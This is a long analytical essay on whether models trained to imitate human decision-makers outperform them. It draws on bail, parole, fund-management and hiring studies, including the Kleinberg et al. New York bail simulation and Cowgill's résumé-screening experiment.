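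Kleinberg and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis outside New York, on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, using data the US Department of Justice had collected between 1990 and 2009. In most of these places judges must also consider public safety, so "crime" there means either a missed appearance or a new arrest. The predicted judge again had better results than the judges. This evidence is weaker because the data did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not compare lenient judges with strict ones or model each judge separately.

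### What judges get predictably wrong

The gap in performance between the model trained to predict judges' decisions and the algorithm trained on outcomes is a rough measure of the errors judges share. Both used recorded facts about the same defendants and applied what they had learned consistently, but only the algorithm trained on outcomes had learned how those facts relate to returning to court.

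At the second fifth's level of detention, discarding the judges' residual lowered missed appearances by a further 3.5 percentage points, and learning from outcomes lowered them by another 6.7. By this measure, the judges' predictable mistakes accounted for about twice as many missed appearances as everything in the residual. At the strictest fifth's level, the two accounted for similar amounts, 9.9 and 9.2 percentage points.

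The judges' mistakes were concentrated among the defendants the algorithm rated riskiest. Judges released more than 90% of the defendants it rated low-risk, which is reasonable. But they also released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and about 56% of those people then failed to appear. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all the additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third came from that group, and the rest came from across the risk scale.

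The researchers used the predicted judge to see where judges struggle. They sorted defendants into five groups by their risk of missing court and looked at how the predicted probability of jail varied within each group. Nearly all low-risk defendants had a low probability. The probabilities varied widely among high-risk defendants, and some were predicted to be treated like low-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues contrast this with school principals, who can identify their best and worst teachers but have trouble telling apart those in the middle.

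This spread is systematic, because the model calculated the probabilities from the file alone. If two equally risky defendants have very different predicted chances of jail, judges must be reacting to recorded facts that have little to do with the risk of missing court, and doing so regularly enough for a model to learn the pattern. The paper concludes that judges give too little weight to important recorded facts such as prior criminal record. Stricter judges did not release more people than lenient ones at any level of predicted risk, which the researchers take as a sign that judges largely agree on how to rank defendants from their files. If so, averaging their rulings can't correct the ranking.

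Other research suggests that judges follow habits when deciding bail. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a British study in which judges relied on a few facts and considered them in a consistent order.

### Did the judges know something?

A judge who has met the defendant might have good reasons for a decision that don't appear in the file. Contraction partly answers this objection, because the stricter judges could use everything they saw in the courtroom when they decided whom else to jail, and the model still chose better without that information.

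But the most lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting trouble in person. The people they released would then be unusually safe, and the model's apparent advantage would reflect the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training an algorithm only on defendants released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict how often defendants released by stricter judges would miss court. If the lenient judges were more skilled, the stricter judges' defendants should have missed court more often than predicted. The predictions were about right for all four of the stricter fifths of judges.

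The researchers also used the fact that the same judge is more lenient at some times and places than at others. If judges use private information well, the people they release in their more lenient periods should miss court less often than the files predict. The researchers found no statistically significant link between a judge's leniency in a given period and misconduct that the files didn't explain.

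Courtroom information may still be useful, since a model can outperform judges even when the part of their decisions it doesn't capture contains some knowledge. The 10% of judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study whose overrides improved on a risk tool probably had such knowledge, and a model of the average judge discards it.

Kleinberg and colleagues go further and conclude that judges misuse what they see. They mention research suggesting that people give too much weight to vivid personal impressions, such as eye contact, and too little to duller facts, such as past behaviour. That is plausible, and Ludwig and Mullainathan later found that a defendant's face helps to predict the ruling. But a tired judge who ignored the defendant would produce the same pattern in the records as an attentive judge misled by eye contact. The contraction test can show that the residual did harm on balance,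 but not what caused the harm.

The researchers also calculated a worst case for the algorithm trained on outcomes, assuming that everyone beyond the most lenient judges' release rate would have missed court if released. Under this assumption, when the algorithm re-ranks all defendants, its reduction in missed appearances shrinks from 24.7% to 14.4%. If it instead holds missed appearances constant and jails fewer people, the reduction in jailing falls from 41.9% to 18.5%. Much of the gain remains because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record.

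### Aims that the score leaves out

Suppose a father of three will probably miss his court date, but a judge releases him because jailing him would put his children in care. The release would count as a mistake under a score that measures only missed appearances. *Omitted payoff bias* is the error of calling a decision worse because the score leaves out some of the decision-maker's aims.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem, since the law requires bail judges to answer only one narrow question. They contrast bail with sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. They argue that it would be foolish to conclude that an algorithm could improve on a judge's sentences just because it predicted reoffending better.

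The researchers also checked several other aims that bail judges might have. When the algorithm trained on missed appearances chose whom to jail, at the judges' overall release rate, re-arrests fell by 11.1% and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. This is evidence against the idea that judges accept more missed appearances in order to prevent violence. To test whether judges release risky people because the jail is full, the researchers required the algorithm to match the city's release rate in each three-month period, which hardly changed its advantage.

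Employment and family were harder to check because the data did not include them, so the researchers turned to a 1981 Philadelphia experiment in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' rulings agreed with the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have had no reason to change. This is indirect evidence at best, since a judge might follow official guidelines out of deference, or to avoid blame if a released defendant does something terrible.

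The researchers ran these checks on the algorithm trained on outcomes. The predicted judge has some protection against omitted payoff bias that an algorithm trained on a single outcome lacks, because it reflects any aim that judges pursue through recorded facts, even if no one has written the aim down. For example, if judges are harder on people charged with violent crimes because they care about violence, a model of their rulings will predict harsher rulings for those people too.

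That protection doesn't extend to the father of three. His children are not in the file, so the judge's mercy becomes part of the residual, which the model discards along with the noise. His case would even count in the model's favour, because jailing him prevents a missed appearance. It is unknown how much of the predicted judge's advantage arose this way. The law doesn't authorise judges to weigh family circumstances for their own sake, though some may do it anyway.

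### Race

At the judges' release rate, Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90.1% of the people jailed by the algorithm trained on outcomes, compared with 88.9% of those the judges jailed. When the researchers prevented the algorithm from jailing more people from either group than the judges had, the reduction in missed appearances hardly changed. The reduction was still 23.0% when they required that neither group make up a larger share of the jail population than of all defendants.

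Those figures don't apply to the predicted judge, which is trained on rulings that may themselves be unequal. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those in jail. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the release decisions. Leaving race out of the data wouldn't necessarily keep this disparity out of a model. If judges are harsher on Black defendants, and Black and white defendants in the data differ in age, charge or arrest record, the model can learn part of the harshness through those facts.

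### From a simulation to a courtroom

No court used the predicted judge. The simulated gains assume what Kleinberg and colleagues call full compliance, meaning that every ruling follows the model. Judges can overrule an algorithm, so the actual results could be better or worse than in the simulation, depending on how well they choose their exceptions. New York's judges already had the checklist recommendation and seem to have given it only modest weight.

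Experience with other tools gives little reason to expect large effects. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. It also finds that comparisons between algorithms and human judges have had mixed results, so the New York findings don't establish that algorithms outperform judges in general.

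According to *Deterrence Effects*, a study of New York City's supervised release programme, a 2020 reform made most defendants in the state ineligible for money bail or pretrial detention. A model trained on rulings from 2008 to 2013 would imitate decisions that judges can no longer make for most defendants.

### A test that allows for private information

The contraction test compares groups of judges. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) describes a way to test whether an individual decision maker makes systematic prediction mistakes, even if they have private information and unknown preferences.

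A judge who makes no such mistakes would set a limit, perhaps a 30% chance of missing court, and release everyone below it and jail everyone above it. The judge may know things that aren't in the file. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, then in every group defined by information in the file, the people released must miss court less than 30% of the time on average, and the people jailed would have missed court more than 30% of the time.

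Now suppose that among defendants with several past missed appearances, 45% of those this judge released failed to appear, and that among defendants with a clean record, at most 35% of those the judge jailed would have failed to appear. Releasing the first group implies a limit of at least 45%, and jailing the second implies a limit of at most 35%. No single limit is consistent with both, whatever private information the judge had.

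Nobody observed what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so a figure like that 35% has to be an upper bound. Researchers can calculate one because cases are assigned to judges almost at random, and more lenient judges released some of the same kinds of people. The test also needs an assumption about the judge's aims. If the judge considers it worse to jail someone with a long record than someone with a clean one, the judge could legitimately apply a different limit to each, and there would be no contradiction. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance which facts may affect how much the judge minds each kind of error and which may affect only the judge's prediction.

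In New York City, the test implies that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting who will fail to appear. The other judges may also make mistakes that the bounds are too loose to detect. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the task as intrinsically challenging even for experienced judges, because people generally find it hard to think in probabilities.

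Rambachan's test supports the view that the judges' errors are real, since neither a preference for leniency nor inside knowledge can explain a failure. It is less informative about whether a model of a failing judge would do better than the judge. A judge who misreads the file in the same way every day would fail the test, and a model could copy those mistakes perfectly. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would also fail, but a model would learn nothing from those decisions.

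### Synthetic crowdsourcing for parole

Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus have proposed using models of this kind in parole hearings, where officials called commissioners decide whether a prisoner may leave prison early. They call the method *synthetic crowdsourcing* and developed it with records from California. A model learns from the past decisions of many commissioners, and its prediction for a new case estimates how the commissioners as a whole would vote. A parole board could use the estimate to flag unusual rulings for review, which would take far less work than having every commissioner hear every case.

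If a prisoner's release depends on which commissioner is sitting that day, simulating a vote of all the commissioners removes most of that influence. Like any vote, it preserves the errors they share.

The simulated voters also know less than real ones would, because none of them has met the prisoner. If twelve commissioners met a prisoner and voted, their separate misreadings would tend to cancel out, and anything important that most of them noticed would count. A simulation leaves out more of this information for parole than for bail, because parole hearings last much longer and commissioners question the prisoner in person.

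Checking the result against outcomes is harder too. Remorse may matter to commissioners for its own sake, which makes omitted payoff bias a more serious problem than in bail. The selective labels problem is also worse where boards refuse most applicants, because contraction needs a lenient group that releases nearly everyone. If a board rarely grants parole, agreement with the simulated vote would show that a ruling was typical, but there would be few outcomes to show whether typical rulings were right.

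## Records in which the unpredicted part of a decision was informative

Discarding the part of a decision that a model can't predict improved on the decisions of New York's bail judges, but other records suggest that this part sometimes contains real knowledge.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of such knowledge. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema this evening, but a friend learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The friend should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's data may include none, so more data of the same kind would hardly help. Psychologists call this the *broken-leg problem*.

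The example is easy because a broken leg is certain and decisive. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker, such as an impression that a defendant is nervous. Someone who treats every such impression as decisive will override the formula too often and may do worse than it would. So the fact that some overrides are justified doesn't show whether the residual in a given set of records is mostly noise or mostly knowledge.

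### Fund managers whose trades surprised a model

Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, tried to predict the trades of 1,706 US share funds from 1990 to 2023. The managers of these funds choose stocks themselves instead of copying an index. Each quarter, for each stock in a fund, the model predicts whether the manager will buy more, sell some or keep the holding within 1% of its current size. Its inputs include the fund's recent returns, the stock's size and past performance, interest rates, what similar funds are doing and how many shares the manager held in earlier quarters. The researchers trained the model on five years of a fund's trades, tested it on the next two, then moved both periods forward by one quarter and repeated the process.

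The model predicted 71% of the trade directions correctly, while always guessing the manager's most common action would have been right 52% of the time. The data contain about 5.4 million combinations of fund, stock and quarter, but the median position is worth zero dollars, so many of these seem to be empty or closed positions. The accuracy figure counts only stocks that a fund had held throughout the previous eight quarters.

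The model was trained to predict trades, whether or not they made money. Its errors are therefore a residual, the part of the trading decisions it did not predict, and Cohen and colleagues tested in three ways whether that residual was associated with higher returns.

| Comparison | Advantage of the less predictable group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The least predictable fifth of funds against the most predictable fifth, over four quarters | 0.79 |
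| Positions the model got wrong against positions it got right in the same funds, per year | 0.91 |
| Stocks in which managers' trades were least predictable against those in which they were most predictable, per year | 4.24 |

The first comparison is the most informative because it uses the funds' own returns. The least predictable fifth of funds beat similar funds by 0.36% over the four quarters, and the most predictable fifth trailed them by 0.42%. For scale, the average fund in the data charged investors 1.26% a year.

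The other two comparisons sort stocks by whether the model correctly predicted the manager's trade, regardless of which way the manager traded. If a manager sold a stock that the model expected them to buy, and the price then rose, the rise would count in favour of unpredictable trades even though the sale was a mistake.

Some other results fit the idea that surprising trades reflect more thought. Managers who had more of their own money in the fund were harder to predict, and managers who ran several funds at once were easier to predict. Managers were also harder to predict on their largest positions. The estimates imply that accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower for a fund's largest holding than for its hundredth largest.

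Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, conference slides about an earlier draft, was not convinced that unpredictable trades are a sign of skill or effort. A manager who drifts from the fund's usual style will be hard to predict, and may beat other funds of that style only because a different style had a good year. Reuter therefore asked for returns adjusted for the kinds of risk each fund took. The 2026 paper reports these returns, and the gap between the two groups of funds stays between 0.78 and 0.82 percentage points.

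Reuter also argued that a test of skill should look at trades the manager chose to make. When investors withdraw their money, managers may have to sell stocks regardless of their views on those stocks. The 2026 paper doesn't separate forced trades from chosen ones, so this objection still applies.

Some of the paper's effect sizes are also implausible. Prediction accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, but Reuter multiplied the estimated effect of fund size by the typical variation in fund size and got a drop in accuracy of about 2,976. The same estimate appears in the 2026 version. The most likely cause is a mix-up of units, which would not affect the return gaps but makes the estimates for fund size and investors' cash flows unusable.

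The most important limit is that the model predicts the direction of a manager's trade but not its size or day, which isn't enough to replicate the trade. Cohen and colleagues did not simulate a fund that followed the model's predictions. They showed that unpredictable managers did better than predictable ones, but not that any manager did better than a model of that manager.

### Why a market differs from a court

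Stock prices depend partly on what investors expect other investors to do. If traders can foresee that a large fund will buy a stock next month, they can buy it first, and the price will rise before the fund buys. The fund will then earn little from the trade, even if its reasons for buying are excellent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that investors may learn predictable strategies and quickly price them in.

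By contrast, the predictable part of a judge's bail decisions keeps its value. If a defendant has missed court five times and any judge would order jail, the predictability of that ruling doesn't make the defendant more likely to return to court. A model that reproduces the predictable part can therefore still decide well.

Competition between investors pushes R_e, the predictability of outcomes from recorded facts, towards zero. In the earlier example R_e was 0.7, and by the lens model equation the judge needed a C of about 0.26 to match the model. If R_e were only 0.05, a C of about 0.013 would be enough. A little knowledge in the residual can therefore put a fund manager ahead of a model, while a judge would need much more. This makes the fund results a poor guide to how much judges or doctors know beyond the file.

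### The reasons behind unpredictable bail rulings

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, researchers from Duke University and Sungkyunkwan University looked up the reasons for rulings that their models couldn't predict. They studied bail hearings from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county releases most misdemeanour defendants without a hearing, so its magistrates, who make the first bail decision, see mostly harder cases, such as domestic violence or a new charge against someone already on bail. They can require money or grant a *personal bond*, which releases the defendant without payment. The final data covered 22,361 cases and 21 magistrates, who granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the rulings.

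The researchers modelled each magistrate with *decision trees*, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25. Many trees can fit the same rulings about equally well, so the researchers generated every small tree that came within 1% of the best one. They called a ruling unexplainable only if all of these trees got it wrong. The share of unexplainable rulings ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates and was about 18% overall. The percentages for different magistrates aren't strictly comparable, because the number of trees per magistrate ranged from seven to 1,188, and a ruling is more likely to match at least one tree when there are more of them.

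The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 unexplainable rulings and traced every one to something that was wrong with the data or missing from it. The causes were of three kinds:

- Some records contained mistakes. On one form, someone had ticked more than one type of bond.
- Some defendants had charges or custody outside Harris County. One had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond.
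- Some rulings depended on details that came up at the hearing. In two cases with the same assault charge, one defendant had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. Only the first received a personal bond.

The defendant who was in custody elsewhere is close to a real broken-leg case. A missed court date usually suggests that someone may miss another, but not if the person was locked up at the time. The mistakes on forms don't reflect how magistrates decide, so a model should ignore them. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 rulings fell into each group.

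The score of 100 out of 100 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers searched for special circumstances only in the rulings that the trees got wrong. The paperwork for predictable rulings might mention just as many, and they report no comparison. County rules also require magistrates in misdemeanour cases to give reasons when they demand money, so a reader will usually find a reason whether or not it was a good one.

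The researchers did not measure whether defendants returned to court or committed new crimes. A magistrate who required cash bail because of a detail from the hearing had a reason, but the ruling was more accurate only if such details predict missed court dates or new crimes. In New York, a model trained to predict judges' decisions outperformed the judges without using any such details.

When two cases were similar, the same magistrate gave the same ruling in both 76% of the time, and two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. The researchers calculated both figures after removing the unexplainable rulings, so each magistrate's true consistency is probably lower than 76%.

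Two rulings picked at random will match about 71% of the time, because 17.5% of rulings go one way and 82.5% the other. The researchers describe 55% as close to random guessing, but compared with 71%, it is strangely low, and 76% is unimpressive. The 55% is possibly so low because the researchers sampled every pair of magistrates equally, so magistrates with few cases and unusual habits counted as much as the busiest ones. The magistrates also heard somewhat different mixes of cases.

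The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the magistrates clearly had different habits. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees fitted to two magistrates produced opposite predictions 94% of the time. A model trained on all the magistrates together would not capture these personal habits or the details from the hearings, so its residual would mix noise with possible knowledge.

### Judges who override a risk tool

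In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Before each decision, the judge saw the output of a risk tool, which adds up points for facts such as age, charges and criminal record and recommends release or jail. The judges went against the tool in 18% of cases, and the researchers could check those decisions against outcomes.

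The researchers asked how each judge would have done by releasing the same number of people but always choosing those with the lowest scores. They had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which was possible because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. For everyone below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released people who missed court or were rearrested, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone.

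This method produced the split mentioned earlier, in which 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. The average judge's choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, and about 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the 90% is about 6 points, so the share of judges who beat the tool could plausibly be close to zero or as high as a fifth.

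Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 judges into two groups to find out how the better ones differed from the rest. The weaker group contained those with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the tool, and the better group contained everyone else. The two groups did not differ detectably in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or how often they overrode the tool, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Both groups responded to the recorded facts in almost the same way.

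Weaker and better judges differed in how they used the other information. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. In a survey, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

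Weaker judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated cases. In an earlier draft of the study (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang 2022), the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they saw someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The better judges' rate hardly changed. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct, so this part of the weaker judges' residual looks like noise.

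### Testing people against models of themselves

The clearest way to tell whether the unpredicted part of a decision reflects knowledge or noise is to compare people's outcomes with those of models trained on their decisions. Angelova and colleagues trained one model on the better judges' rulings and another on the weaker judges', using only the recorded facts. They had each model release as many people as the judges had. The two models did about equally well, and only slightly worse than the risk tool. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

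The 2022 draft divides each group's difference from the risk tool into a part that the recorded facts predict and a part they don't. Positive numbers mean more misconduct than under the tool. The predictable parts for the two separate groups are calculated by subtraction.

| Judges | Total difference (percentage points) | Predictable part | Unpredictable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.4 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
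| Better group | −1.5 | +0.4 | −1.9 |
| Weaker group | +3.5 | +0.4 | +3.1 |

Replacing every judge with a model of the judges would therefore have reduced misconduct overall but increased it among the better judges' defendants.

The researchers sorted judges into groups by their results, which exaggerates this contrast somewhat. Some judges landed in the better group through luck, and luck would show up in the unpredictable part of their decisions. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. After adjusting for statistical noise, Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the two halves.

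A judge can also do worse in this comparison and still know something useful. Suppose 100 defendants all look safe on file, but 15 of them would miss court if released. A judge jails ten of the 100 for reasons that aren't in the file. If those reasons were unrelated to the risk of missing court, one or two of the ten would have missed court if released. If four would have, the judge knew something about their risk that wasn't in the file.

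The model would release all ten people the judge jailed and instead jail ten who look riskier on file, whom the judge had released. If five of those ten would have missed court, the model still does better than the judge, because it prevents five missed appearances and the judge prevented four. But a court that used only the model would lose what the judge knew about those four. It could do better than either by generally following the model and allowing exceptions for the specific kinds of reason that had proved reliable, such as proof that a defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

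## Hiring: a field experiment with a model trained on past screening

The New York comparison was a simulation, but one large company has tested a similar model on real job applicants. The company let the model overrule its résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases, then followed the applicants the screeners would have rejected. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes the experiment and offers a theory of why the model did well.

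### What the model learned from

The company was hiring software engineers at one location. A screener read each résumé and decided whether to interview the applicant. Employees then held the interviews, and the company made an offer to everyone who passed.

The model's training data came from four years of past applications for the same job. The company labelled an application a success if it had ended in an offer and a failure otherwise, so applicants a screener had rejected counted as failures, just like those who had failed the interview.

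This label combines two human decisions, the screener's and the interviewers'. The model was meant to improve on the screeners, and the interview result is an outcome of their decisions because it shows whether the people they picked met the company's own standards. But the label also counts every applicant a screener rejected as a failure, whether or not the screener was right, so training on it falls between behaviour cloning and training on outcomes.

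The model used only the résumé, including schools, past employers, listed skills and word counts. The screeners could read the same résumé and look up any university they didn't know, so any advantage the model had must have come from making better use of the same facts.

### A coin toss for interviews

The model scored about 40,000 applications as they arrived over roughly a year. It estimated that about 800 applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A computer gave each of these applicants a 50% chance of a guaranteed interview. The rest went to the screeners as usual, along with everyone who had scored below 10%. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, and the company's database made it look as if a screener had chosen the applicants who were guaranteed an interview.

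The screeners interviewed about 50% of the applicants who lost the toss. About 80% of the winners got an interview, and the other 20% had withdrawn, usually to take another job. The extra 30% are the applicants the model and the screeners disagreed about.

Nobody can say which of the winners belong to that 30%, but their success rate follows by subtraction:

(offer rate of winners − offer rate of losers) / (interview rate of winners − interview rate of losers)

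With about 400 winners, the guarantee led to about 120 extra interviews. If the winners received 44 more offers than the losers, those offers must have come from the extra interviews, which gives a pass rate of 37%, the same rate Cowgill reports.

| People the model approved and the screeners would have rejected | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the interviews | 37% | 14% more likely than applicants whom both approved |
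| Accepted the offer | 87% | About 15% higher than the average in the control group |
| Showed signs of a competing offer | Not given | 12% less likely |
| Code added and deleted per day | Not given | 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more than the screeners' picks from the same pool |

Cowgill sometimes writes percentage points as percentages, so the 14% could mean 14 percent or 14 percentage points. Either way, the screeners were turning away people who did at least as well as the ones they let through. The screeners' most common reason for rejecting them was a lack of qualifications.

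These people tended to have unusual backgrounds, such as a degree from a less famous college, no previous job or no referral from an employee. Other employers may have overlooked them too, which would explain why so many accepted offers. Interviewers rated them no higher than other candidates on general aptitude but higher on leadership and fit with the company's culture, qualities that a person might be expected to spot better than a word-counting program.

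The screeners' mistakes seem to have been fairly simple. A short formula that approximated the model achieved 70% to 90% of the model's benefit, so most of the gain came from weighting a few facts better. This resembles Dawes's finding that people choose the right facts but combine them poorly. Cowgill adds that the right weights for the short formula might be impossible to find without building the large model first.

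The experiment also tested whether the screeners had useful information that the model lacked. Screeners saw the files of the applicants who had won the toss, learned that the algorithm had recommended an interview, and rated each applicant from 1 to 5. (Cowgill also writes that the company hid the algorithm's role from recruiting staff, and doesn't explain how both can be true.) These ratings helped to predict who would pass the interviews, but added nothing to the prediction once Cowgill took the model's score into account. This isn't surprising, because screeners who never meet the applicant have less chance than a judge to pick up private information.

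### How far one company's experiment goes

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most comparisons between models and people. The company interviewed the rejected applicants, so Cowgill doesn't have to guess how they would have done and avoids the selective labels problem in the bail records. Interviewers who didn't know about the experiment evaluated the applicants.

But of the roughly 120 extra people interviewed, about 44 received offers and about 39 accepted, so the productivity result is based on only around 40 engineers. Lines of code are also a crude measure of an engineer's work, although the company reviewed code for quality and didn't reward people for volume.

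The company guaranteed interviews to some applicants and never took one away, so the experiment shows what a model can add to human screening, but not what would happen if it replaced the screeners. The 800 applicants the model approved accounted for only about 30% of the people hired from this pool. The other 70% had scored below the threshold, so a company that interviewed only the model's picks would not have hired them.

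The model increased hiring of women and racial minorities, but in this design the extra interviews could only add people to the list. Finding out whom the model would have excluded would require giving it and the screeners the same number of places. Cowgill did run a comparison with equal numbers of interviews and reports that the model still had the higher success rate, but the draft gives no figures for this comparison.

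The 2020 draft is unfinished and has blanks where some comparisons should be, including how much better the model's extra candidates did than those only the screeners had picked. Cowgill's CV (2026) doesn't list the paper among selected publications, papers under review or work in progress. The main result is believable, given the random assignment, but it comes from one job at one company, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

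### How inconsistency can reveal undervalued applicants

Cowgill's explanation, set out at greater length in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), is that the model could avoid copying any prejudice the screeners had against unusual applicants because the screeners were also inconsistent. They sometimes interviewed people they would normally have rejected, perhaps because they were in a good mood or because a colleague with different tastes was on duty. These lapses served as accidental experiments. If the unusual applicants then did very well, the records contained evidence that the usual practice was wrong.

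Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses between two applicants, a graduate of a famous university and a self-taught programmer. The screener prefers graduates, but only 30% of them pass the interview, compared with 60% of self-taught programmers. The table shows 1,000 choices by a fairly consistent screener, who picks the self-taught programmer 10% of the time, and by an inconsistent one, who does so 40% of the time.

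| | Fairly consistent screener | Inconsistent screener |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates interviewed | 900 | 600 |
| Graduates who get offers | 270 | 180 |
| Self-taught programmers interviewed | 100 | 400 |
| Self-taught programmers who get offers | 60 | 240 |
| Total offers | 330 | 420 |
| Group that the model prefers | Graduates | Self-taught |
| Offers if the model makes the next 1,000 choices | 300 | 600 |

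The model trains on 1,000 applicants from each group and counts everyone without an offer as a failure. It learns from the consistent screener that 27% of graduates and 6% of self-taught programmers succeed, so it always picks the graduate. It does worse than the screener, who occasionally lapses and lets in some of the better candidates. It learns from the inconsistent screener that 18% of graduates and 24% of self-taught programmers succeed, so it favors self-taught programmers, reversing the screener's preference.

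In general, let q be how often the screener picks the undervalued group, p₁ that group's pass rate and p₀ the favoured group's. The model compares q·p₁ with (1−q)·p₀, so it discovers the better group only if

q > p₀/(p₀+p₁)

which is one third in this example. Below that level the model turns an occasional prejudice into an absolute rule. If q is zero, the record contains no self-taught programmers who were interviewed, and the model does exactly as well as the screener.

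The larger the real difference between the groups, the less inconsistent the screener has to be for the model to discover the error. If self-taught programmers passed 90% of the time and graduates 10%, the screener would have to pick self-taught programmers only slightly more than 10% of the time. Cowgill sometimes says that large biases need less noise to correct, which is easy to misread. In the formula, a large gap in pass rates helps, but a stronger dislike of self-taught programmers lowers q and makes the error harder to discover.

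Even when the model picks the right group, it underestimates that group. In the inconsistent screener's record, self-taught programmers appear a third more likely to succeed than graduates, but they are twice as likely. Cowgill proves that this kind of bias disappears completely only if the screeners chose at random.

### Why the interview result matters

Averaging improves decisions by removing noise, but here the noise is informative because the model is trained on interview results as well as the screeners' choices. Both screeners in the example usually pick the graduate. A model trained only on their choices, and always acting on its best prediction, would pick the graduate every time. It would produce 300 offers whichever screener it learned from, fewer than either screener produces. Both screeners make the same error in preferring graduates, and the model can't detect it from their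 inconsistency without also learning how the interviews went.

Cowgill suggests that chess programs trained on human games benefit from the same mechanism. This can be true only of programs that learned from the results of games as well as the moves. Denoising alone can explain ChessFormer's improvement at low temperature.

The choice of label also determines how much noise is enough. If the model were trained only on people who were interviewed, the pass rates in its data would be 60% and 30% in both columns of the table, and a hundred self-taught programmers would be plenty to reveal the difference. The threshold is one third because the company labels people who were never interviewed as failures.

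The theory assumes that lapses have nothing to do with how good the applicant is. Suppose a screener interviews self-taught programmers only when they have built something impressive that the data don't record. The 60% pass rate among those interviewed would then be a poor guide to how other self-taught programmers would do, and a model that relied on it would overestimate their chances of passing.

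Prejudiced interviewers can also stop the method from working. If they fail half of the self-taught programmers who deserve to pass, the group's recorded pass rate falls to 30%, the same as the graduates'. The model then can't learn that self-taught programmers are better, however erratic the screeners are, as long as the screeners pick graduates at least half the time.

### When better screeners leave worse data

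Noise makes a screener's decisions worse whenever the screener's usual choice is right, but it can make the record of those decisions more useful for training a model. Cowgill concludes that experts may be a poor source of training data if they are more consistent than novices and just as biased. For example, an expert who has rejected every self-taught programmer for 20 years has left no evidence of how those programmers would have done.

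This argument applies to decisions that determine which outcomes can be observed, such as interviews, loans or bail. It is not a reason to prefer careless labels on photographs, because a photograph's contents can be known without anyone approving it first.

Cowgill's theory also implies that the common practice of judging a model by how closely it fits past decisions can lead engineers away from the cases where a model could help most. A model trained on the record of a perfectly consistent screener will predict that record very well but won't improve on the screener's decisions. In the theory, the largest improvements come where screeners are both biased and noisy, and the model fits past decisions relatively badly in those cases.

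It is less clear whether accidental experiments explain the company's results. Cowgill writes that the strongest effects came from applicants whom screeners had judged inconsistently in the past, as the theory predicts. But the draft's "Role of Noise" section is empty, so there are no figures to check.

Once a successful model replaces human screeners, it makes decisions the same way every time, so the human lapses it learned from stop. A company that wants to keep improving the model would then have to experiment on purpose.

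### A model that looks for unfamiliar applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a model that does this and tested it on the records of a different company. The data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between 2016 and 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of the applications without meeting the applicants, and only 10% of the interviews led to a hire.

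The researchers trained a *supervised* model to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They used only people who had been interviewed, because counting the rest as failures would treat the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality. The second model, which explores, starts from the same prediction but adds a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants seem equally promising, this model picks the one less like the people the company has already seen. Both models chose as many people as the recruiters had and were retrained as new results came in.

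| Who chooses | Hired, of those chosen | Black or Hispanic, of those chosen | Women, of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
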